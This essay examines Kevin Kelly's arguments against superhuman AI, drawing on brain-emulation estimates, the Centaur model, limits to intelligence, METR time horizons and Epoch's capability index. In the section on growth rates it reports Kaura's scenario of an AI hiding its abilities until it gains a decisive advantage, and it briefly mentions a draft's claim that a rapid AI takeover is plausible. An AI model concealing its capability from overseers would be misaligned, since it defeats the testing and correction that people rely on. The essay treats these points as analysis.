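In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees thought that copying a brain would require a level of detail between individual neurons and the brain's chemistry. By these figures, copying a brain would take at least a thousand times as much computing as Carlsmith's best guess for performing the same tasks, and perhaps ten billion times as much.

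Computers with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were already affordable in 2020. Carlsmith lists a chip with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000, so ten of them would have cost about $100,000. Each draws up to 300 watts, so the ten would draw up to 3 kilowatts, 150 times the brain's 20 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost up to 30 cents an hour. A computer can therefore be far less efficient than a brain and still cost less per hour to power than almost anyone earns. These figures leave out cooling and are based on the assumption, which Carlsmith also makes, that the chips have enough memory and fast enough connections between them, so a real system would cost more.

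### How close is anyone to copying a brain?

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style convincingly but would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that isn't in the diary. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

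By that standard, nobody has emulated a human brain or come close. No team has yet recorded the individual signals of at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have full wiring diagrams for worms and fruit flies. For humans, the largest sample mapped in enough detail to show the connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. The first release of that map included only 104 cells that people had fully checked.

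Supercomputers can already simulate as many neurons as the human brain has, but not in real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections, run on 14,012 graphics chips. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, and up to about 119 seconds at higher firing rates. An earlier model of just the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, ran 578 times slower than real time.

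*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) went further, simulating 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, and 100 trillion connections on 11.2 million processor cores. But the neurons are very simple. The wiring follows statistics inferred from brain scans, and the strengths of the connections are random numbers from a bell curve. The model has none of a person's memories or skills, and it can't learn any because its connections never change.

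*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that running a human-scale brain model in real time would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Such estimates are very uncertain. For a mouse brain, the summary gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the full report gives about 10¹⁴, at least fifty times less.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. The first map of a worm's wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The overview projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to $86 billion, but the map would still leave out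 much of the chemistry that determines how neurons behave. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

Kelly's third counter-claim is therefore right, for now, about copying human brains. But much of the cost comes from finding out what is in a brain, while the problem he described was that silicon is the wrong material to run it on.

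### What language models cost to run

Companies that want machines to do human work have mostly ignored brain emulation. Language models run on ordinary silicon chips and can already do some freelance work to a professional standard. They can also use much less computing than the estimates for a brain. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with 70 billion parameters that writes ten tokens a second therefore uses about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about one seven-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure, though it can do only some of what a brain does.

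The price of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the cheapest models that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. Their price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, a nearly 290-fold drop.

The cost of a whole job doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate. The best models cost more than models that only match an older standard, and models that reason at length or work as agents generate many more tokens per task. Still, Kelly treated cost as a lasting constraint, while the cost of doing the work has been falling fast.

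### Does human-like thought need human-like tissue?

Kelly claims that only human-like wet tissue can produce very human-like thinking. Centaur is an ambitious attempt to get human-like behaviour from silicon. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on records of 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made over ten million choices. They left the original model unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of its size. The extra training took about five days on one graphics chip. Nature published the final version of the paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, in July 2025.

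Binz and colleagues left a tenth of the participants in each experiment out of Centaur's training data, then measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices those participants made. The typical probability, converted from the logarithms the researchers report, was about 64 per cent for Centaur, 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

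Centaur also worked on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one, people chose between magic carpets, while the training data had only a version with spaceships. In another, they chose among three options instead of two. Centaur did much less well on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training. The typical probability it gave to people's answers was only about 19 per cent, against 15 per cent for Llama. The questions came from an American law school admission test that offers five answers to each, so if the experiment did the same, giving every answer an equal probability would have done just as well.

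Binz and colleagues then looked for signs that Centaur's internal processing resembles people's. They used its internal numbers to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the carpet task or an abstract version of it. Centaur's numbers predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained it on brain activity. This is suggestive but weak evidence of a shared process, because two systems that keep track of the same facts, such as which option paid off last time, will have correlated internal states even if they use those facts differently.

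Several cognitive scientists doubted that Centaur thinks as we do (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*). The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested the model and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating success at predicting behaviour as a sign that the model shares the mechanisms of human thought.

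In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, Centaur is a simulation. It shows that silicon can produce human-like choices in many experiments at little extra cost once a language model exists. Kelly was writing about a human-like thought process, so Centaur doesn't refute him, and he would have predicted the differences that Bowers found.

But those differences don't show that the material causes them. Centaur's memory differs from ours because of how its designers arranged the calculations, and the same chips could run a program with a much worse memory. To support Kelly's claim, engineers would have to run the same process in tissue and in silicon and get different thinking. The closest thing to such a test comes from fruit flies. Models built from the fly's wiring diagram have correctly predicted how its neurons respond and what some circuits do in feeding and grooming, and one graphics chip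 can simulate an entire nervous system of that size. The models leave out much of the fly's chemistry and cover only a few behaviours, but so far they give no sign that the process needs living tissue.

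## Is there a limit to intelligence, and could humans be near it?

Kelly's fourth heading raises the possibility that a machine doing a brain's work in silicon still couldn't do it much better than a brain. He combines two claims there. The first is that intelligence is finite. The second is that the limit may be at the human level or a little above it, which he puts as a question on The Technium, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The first claim could be true even if the second is false, and only the second would be a reason not to expect superintelligence.

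### Are all physical quantities finite?

Kelly argues that no physical quantity is infinite, as far as scientists know, and that reason is therefore probably finite too. His examples are temperature, space, time and speed. Speed supports his argument best, because nothing can travel faster than light. Temperature has a lowest value, absolute zero, but physicists haven't established a highest one. The universe as we know it began 13.8 billion years ago, but it may have no end.

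Kelly is wrong that science has found space to be finite. The part of the universe we can see is about 93 billion light-years across, but nobody knows how much lies beyond it. Measurements show that space is flat to within 0.4 per cent, meaning it follows the geometry taught in schools. The simplest flat space goes on for ever. A flat space can also be finite if it joins up with itself, as in a video game where a spaceship leaves the right edge and reappears on the left.

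The inference would fail even with better examples. Every mind could be finite without there being a greatest possible mind, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one.

Kelly could make a stronger argument from physics, because a computer with limited size and energy can do only a limited amount of computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is 5 × 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's estimate of what the brain's tasks require, so if this is the limit, humans are nowhere near it. However, nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, and more operations don't guarantee better thinking.

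None of Kelly's critics defended infinite intelligence. Well-known AI researchers made a cruder version of his argument, concluding that "concerns about superintelligence are overblown" simply because intelligence is finite. Russell dismissed this without refuting it, and he was right to do so, because the argument doesn't address whether the limit is low enough to keep us safe. Kelly at least suggests that it might be. Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, grants that no mind could solve every problem but denies that this matters. Even a fairly short list of important problems that are easy for an AI and impossible for us would give us reason to worry.

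Knowing that intelligence has a limit doesn't tell us whether humans are near it. Some limits leave a lot of room for improvement. The sprinter Usain Bolt reached about 12.4 metres per second, and light is 24 million times faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has travelled about 15,000 times as fast as Bolt, which is still less than a thousandth of the speed of light. Other limits are close. Large electrical transformers already pass on more than 99 per cent of the energy they receive, so nobody will ever build one that passes on 2 per cent more.

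### Who has to produce the evidence?

Kelly asks for evidence that humans are not at the limit of intelligence but, as Kaura points out, he gives no evidence that they are. Elsewhere in his article, Russell asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He was responding to a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, questioning whether a race of superhuman robots was even possible.

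Each side expects the other to produce the evidence, but Kelly's demand is easier to meet. A single machine that beats humans at a task shows that they weren't at the limit for that task, while proving that they were would require ruling out every possible design that could do better.

In a 2008 essay quoted in *Think Twice*, Kelly saw nothing in physics or the human mind to rule out a machine with human-level intelligence. He thought a smarter machine was probably possible too, though he was less sure of that. The 2017 essay contains no new evidence that would explain his change of view.

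People reason better with pen, paper and a calculator, which is also evidence against Kelly. These tools wouldn't help if unaided brains already thought as well as possible. Kaura notes that our most accurate thinking depends on formal methods and computers, and that our quick judgements rely on crude approximations.

### What stopped the brain from getting better?

Kaura gives several reasons why evolution might have stopped improving the brain, and none of them is a limit on thinking itself:

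- **Energy:** the brain makes up about 2 per cent of our weight but uses about 20 per cent of our energy at rest. A bigger one would need more food and produce more heat.
- **Birth:** a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also suits walking upright.
- **Neuron size:** smaller neurons would be closer together and could communicate faster, but ours are already near the size at which they start to misfire at random.
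- **Signalling speed:** in a big enough brain, signals between distant regions would arrive too late for an animal that has to survive in the wild.

Birth limits brain size less than it seems to, since our brains more than triple in size after birth. None of the four constraints applies to computers, at least in this form. A computer can fill a warehouse and use as much power as its owners will pay for. Its signals travel at more than 100 million metres per second, compared with about 120 metres per second in the fastest nerves. Kaura accepts that silicon has limits too, but expects machines to be far ahead of us before they reach those limits. Evolution also had to improve the brain through small changes to what was already there, while engineers can start again with a different design.

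Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper in Physica Scripta, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, bases an argument on similar constraints. Sotala, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, sees no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at exactly the level our biology allows, since biological constraints such as the width of the pelvis have nothing to do with how hard physics is.

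This is a good argument, but it has a gap. Natural selection favours a bigger brain only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If extra intelligence became much less useful just above our level, brains would have stopped growing there for that reason, so the match would not be a coincidence. But the benefits that drove selection were surviving and raising children in small groups. Extra intelligence could have stopped helping with this long before it stopped helping with mathematics or military strategy.

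Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had made a more general case in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They listed seven advantages that a machine could have over a human mind:

- more hardware than fits in a skull
- faster communication between its parts
- longer chains of steps in the same time, because neurons fire slowly
- the ability to make copies of itself
- the ability to edit its own workings and test the result
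- copies that share a goal, without the rivalries that divide people
- fewer built-in errors of reasoning

The first four are ordinary features of computers, while the other three depend on how engineers build the machine. For instance, developers can change any number inside a language model, but they seldom know which change would make it more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave good reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but they had no way to measure by how much.

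### Sotala's argument from human experts

Sotala tried to work out where there might be room for intelligence to improve beyond the human level. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best achieve one's goals, so a limit on prediction is also a limit on intelligence. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2016 that uncertainty builds up as we look further ahead, until more computing no longer helps. Sotala agrees that such limits exist but says it doesn't follow that humans are close to them.

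To see what better prediction would require, he looks at how human experts predict. In one of his examples, a fire officer's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The officer felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He had unconsciously compared the scene with patterns learned from earlier fires. People develop such intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they soon find out whether their judgments were right. That is why weather forecasters and chess masters become good at their work, while stockbrokers mostly don't.

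Experts therefore need a large stock of patterns and the ability to simulate what will happen next. Sotala thinks machines could do better at both.

On simulation, Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people can typically handle about three causes and six steps in their heads. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables. Results from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events, suggest that considering even a few more factors might be enough to improve predictions. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Sotala's 2016 draft gives their first-year error as 0.25, against 0.37 for the rest, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.5. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on the contest,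 so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

On patterns, Sotala points out that software using only people's Facebook "likes" has judged their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. He adds that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a proper theory. A subject that seems unpredictable to us may therefore be predictable to a more capable mind.

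He also argues that extra intelligence keeps bringing benefits throughout the human range. A long-running American study followed people who had scored in the top 1 per cent on ability tests when young. In the lowest quarter of that group, 20 per cent earned doctorates and 3.8 per cent earned patents, compared with 32 per cent and 7.5 per cent in the highest quarter. This shows that the benefits continue among very able people. But it can't show what happens above the level of the most able person, and people get doctorates and jobs partly by being ahead of rivals.

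Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for everything, but that an AI might still adapt to events better and faster than its human opponents. An expert chess player beats a novice in much the same way, without working out the whole game in advance.

In the draft, Sotala made the bolder claims that the limits of prediction hardly restrict AI in practice and that an AI takeover within days or weeks was plausible. He also suggested that AlphaGo had learned Go about twenty times faster than the professional Lee Sedol. The manuscript he revised after peer review omits all three statements but keeps the claim that AI has a reasonable chance of substantially outperforming humans in many fields. That claim is enough to answer Kelly's question, though the support for it is indirect.

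### Tasks with low ceilings

Mathematicians have proved many limits that apply to any mind, and people are already close to them on some tasks. Anissimov therefore goes too far in the other direction when he argues in *Think Twice* that a lesser intelligence cannot set definite limits on what a higher one can achieve, except perhaps those set by the laws of physics.

One example is putting a million names in order by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ starting orders. There are 1,000,000! possible orders (a million multiplied by every smaller whole number), so a method that always works must sometimes need at least

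log₂(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.49 million comparisons

Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 18.95 million comparisons to sort a million items. A superintelligence that sorted by comparison could lower that worst case by at most 2.4 per cent.

People also came close to the limit at draughts, or checkers. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a mistake. Even a superintelligence would therefore have had few chances to beat Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, who lost only a handful of games in more than forty years. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

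In weather forecasting, the obstacle is chaos, which makes small errors in the starting measurements grow. Sotala discusses this as a case where looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Suppose that errors double every two days. A forecast then stays useful for

2 × log₂(E / e) days

where e is the initial error and E is the largest error we can tolerate. Halving the initial error gains two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate gain only about twenty. The real atmosphere is harsher, because very small errors grow faster, and meteorologists often put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. Better methods still help within that limit. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. But no amount of intelligence can recover a measurement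 that nobody took.

### How far above us have machines got?

Go turned out to have far more room for improvement beyond human play than draughts did, even though people had been studying it for more than two thousand years. In October 2017, six months after Kelly's essay, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 the year before.

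In chess, ratings give a rough measure of the gap. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2882, the highest any human has reached, while the best programs are rated above 3600. Against a program rated 720 points higher, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games. This estimate is rough because programs and people are rated against separate pools of opponents. The best programs now draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position, so they may be near the limit of chess. If so, chess has a limit, as Kelly expected, but it is well above the best human play.

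Superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15, using a tactic that another program had found. Board games are also unusually favourable to machines, because the rules are fixed and a program can practise without limit.

Humans were not at the limit in science either, which is a harder test. In an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins, the best score on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 out of 100 in 2016 to 87 in 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

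Forecasting world events is the best case for Kelly's suggestion. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model it had tested. The superforecasters had an error score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the model, on a scale where always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The models were improving fast enough to catch up in about a year. Catching up wouldn't show how much better anyone could forecast, though, since nobody knows how much of politics is predictable.

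The suggestion that humans are at the limit of intelligence in general is therefore false. Kaura and Sotala gave good reasons to doubt it, but the machines' results are much stronger evidence. Kelly's milder suggestion, that the limit is "only a short distance away", is harder to refute because he doesn't say how to measure the distance. For example, the best Go programs beat professionals in almost every even game, but a head start of two or three stones can make the contest close. A nearby limit also wouldn't be very reassuring, because small advantages add up. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game has an 84 per cent chance of winning a match of 101 games.

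## Is machine ability growing exponentially?

Kelly writes on The Technium that people who expect a superhuman AI assume that intelligence is growing exponentially, meaning that it "doubles in power on some regular interval". He found no evidence of this by any measure. In his view, only the resources that people put into AI were growing exponentially, while the results were not getting twice as good every three years, or even every ten.

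Kelly asked many AI experts for evidence of exponential growth. They told him that progress didn't work that way and that nobody had a metric for intelligence. The second answer weakens the first, because without a metric nobody can show whether intelligence is doubling. Kelly had good reason in 2017 to call exponential growth unproven, but he went further and wrote that AI was "clearly not increasing exponentially".

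### Kurzweil's levels

Kelly also asked Ray Kurzweil this question. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by adding levels to a hierarchy, and he compared its progress with the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Since both are growing exponentially, he wrote, "we can expect to add levels linearly".

Suppose each level takes ten times as much computing as the one before, and the available computing doubles every six months. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so machines would reach a new level about every 20 months. If the available computing stopped growing, they would stop reaching new levels.

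Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, and it does describe steady gains from rapidly growing effort. But Kurzweil wasn't conceding much. He thought AI was not many levels short of the neocortex, and he was still "comfortable" with his forecast for 2029. The number of levels also doesn't measure ability, since one more level might let a machine do slightly more than before or ten times as much.

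Kurzweil and Kelly had argued about exponential growth before. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed with Kelly that such growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere on the curve, but said its effects can still be explosive. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far greater consequences. In 2006 Kurzweil described exponential growth in the price-performance, capacity and bandwidth of information technology, which are all inputs to AI, so his later answer to Kelly was consistent with his earlier position.

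### Could steady growth be enough?

In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura accepts that Kelly is probably right about the lack of evidence for exponential growth, especially as lasting improvement would presumably need more hardware. But Kaura doesn't think the danger depends on it. An AI that improved itself at a roughly linear or irregular pace could still reach a point where we couldn't follow what it was doing. If its values differed from ours, it would also have a reason to hide its ability until it had a decisive advantage. The process might take years and still look sudden to us.

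Kaura is right that machines don't need to improve exponentially to surpass humans. Human abilities change little from one decade to the next, so a machine that keeps improving at any steady rate will eventually pass them unless it reaches a limit first. Slower growth would still help oversight by giving people more time to test each version and correct mistakes. Kaura responds to this point by raising concealment, which depends on an AI's goals rather than how fast it improves.

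### One chess program, three curves

Kaura may have conceded too much, because whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo rating points a year against the same unchanging opponent. The rating formula that gave Carlsen's chances against a computer implies that the program's odds multiply by 10^(100/400), or about 1.8, each year, with a draw counting as half a win.

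| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds double about every 14 months, which is exponential growth by Kelly's definition. The share of the points rises by 14 percentage points in the first year but only 6 in the fourth, so progress appears to stall in that column.

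Chess programs gained very roughly 50 rating points a year for decades before 2017, so their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every two and a half years. Kelly's phrase "no matter how you measure it" was therefore too strong even in 2017. He could reply that winning odds are a poor measure of skill. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the best chess programs will never lose to a person, yet we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess.

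The same post explains that a claim about doubling requires a scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius isn't the absence of heat. No test of intelligence has such a zero, so "twice as smart" has no agreed meaning. Kelly's statement that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years is therefore as unclear as the claim he was rejecting.

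### METR's time horizon

Time does have a true zero, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used time to build the best-known measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

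chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A 50 per cent success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

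On this measure AI has improved very fast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, while METR's original paper put the horizon of o3, a 2025 model, at about 110 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, five times as fast as the three-year doubling that Kelly said wasn't happening. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). *METR Time Horizons* puts growth under the revised estimates at about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months.

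By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

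*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argued that growth might soon level off. It fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Such a curve is steepest at half its final height. The best horizon in June 2025 was about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of very roughly four hours, but within a year METR was warning about estimates above 16 hours. METR had explained that such fits go wrong because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The paper's broader suggestion, that training models to reason gave a temporary boost after other sources of progress had run out, is harder to rule out.

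### How much does the horizon prove?

METR's chart has shaped many people's view of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The chart has also drawn a lot of criticism, some of which applies more to the length of the time horizons than to their growth.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as big as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder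 tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could also affect the doubling time.

The choice of tasks matters more. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that can't be scored automatically. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed in length.

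*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, at 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also compared the companies' figures with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

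An 80 per cent horizon is a harsh test of messy work, because even a very capable model will score badly if a fifth of real tasks fail through missing information or a badly stated goal. A fixed gap between tests and real work would also delay exponential growth without stopping it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would lag by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by three years if they double every seven. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, but this is the best evidence that the doubling times from tests may not apply to ordinary work.

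### The straight line on Epoch's index

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The rise has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extending that line gave a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent chance that the next leading model would score between roughly 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of the predicted range and about five months ahead of the line, and Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it.

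This growth is linear, while METR found exponential growth, but the two results don't conflict. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, so we can compare the same models on both scales.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | Horizon on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 122 | 24 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 1.9 hours |
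| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148 | 11.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 37.7 hours |

From the first row to the last, the index rises by 33 points while the horizon becomes 94 times as long, or about five points for each doubling of the horizon. Horizon lengths depend heavily on the tasks, since GPT-5's horizon here is six times the one METR measured, but the doubling time of about five months is within the range of METR's estimates.

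The index works like a chess rating, in that adding points multiplies a model's odds of success. With the slopes Epoch gives for two of its benchmarks, 14 more points multiply the odds by about 3 on WeirdML and by about 19 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The post about the y-axis therefore says the two famous graphs are essentially the same, with the vertical axis transformed. It adds that if hours measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it. Nobody believes that, so a model with twice the horizon isn't twice as intelligent.

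The faster rise since 2024 may also be less general than it looks. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. It found none on a version of WeirdML, but had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The y-axis post suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain the speed-up in both the index and the time horizon, because people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do.

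### What the inputs have bought

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the computing used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or grew four to five times each year. Investment also grew faster than Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Kelly was right about the inputs, which have kept growing much as he described.

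Kelly was also right that in 2017 nobody had a general measure on which AI was improving exponentially. METR's measurements begin with models from 2019, and the leading trend on Epoch's index begins with GPT-4 in 2023. But his contrast between rapidly growing inputs and modest results no longer holds on every measure. METR's horizons, which measure task length, grew by a factor of 3.3 a year on the original estimate and 10 on the later one, so they have roughly kept up with the growth in computing or outpaced it. That is evidence of regular doubling in what AI can do, unless there is a reason not to count task length.

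There are fair reasons not to count it as intelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* treats a horizon that triples every year as AI becoming "over three times more capable each year", and projects a thousandfold gain within six years. Kelly objected to this inference, and he would still be right to do so. The tests are also a limited guide to useful work, as Hong's trials of the top models on Epoch's own office tasks showed.

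The pattern Kelly drew from Kurzweil's reply, of exponential inputs for steady gains, is also still defensible. If training compute has kept growing four- or fivefold a year since 2024, each further point on Epoch's index has come with about 10 to 13 per cent more computing. On that pattern, the index keeps rising in a straight line only while companies can keep multiplying their inputs. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Companies could expand reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, very quickly while it used a small share of their computing. Once it uses a large share, it can't grow much faster than their total computing.

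But progress depends on training methods as well as computing. The index began rising more than twice as fast when reasoning models appeared, and they came from a change in training methods as well as from more chips. Another such change could make the index rise even faster, whether people or AI discover it.

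## Can thinking alone speed up discovery?

Kelly's fifth counter-claim is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. For example, even an AI with the best test scores in the world could have to wait for cells to grow in a dish. Kelly uses the word *thinkism* for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back.

The word "thinkism" comes from *Thinkism*, a short essay Kelly posted on his blog on 29 September 2008. He reused much of its text in the 2017 essay and has since republished the original on Substack, which still includes his assurance that readers needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetime.

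In 2008, though, Kelly's whole case was his argument against thinkism. He accepted that a machine smarter than us was probably possible, and thought one could well appear by 2045 or long before, most likely from Google. By 2017 he was calling superhuman AI a myth, and the old argument had become a fallback that would apply even if somebody built such a machine. He had also become surer that AI would speed up scientific discovery significantly, writing that it would "hopefully" do so in 2008 and "certainly" in 2017.

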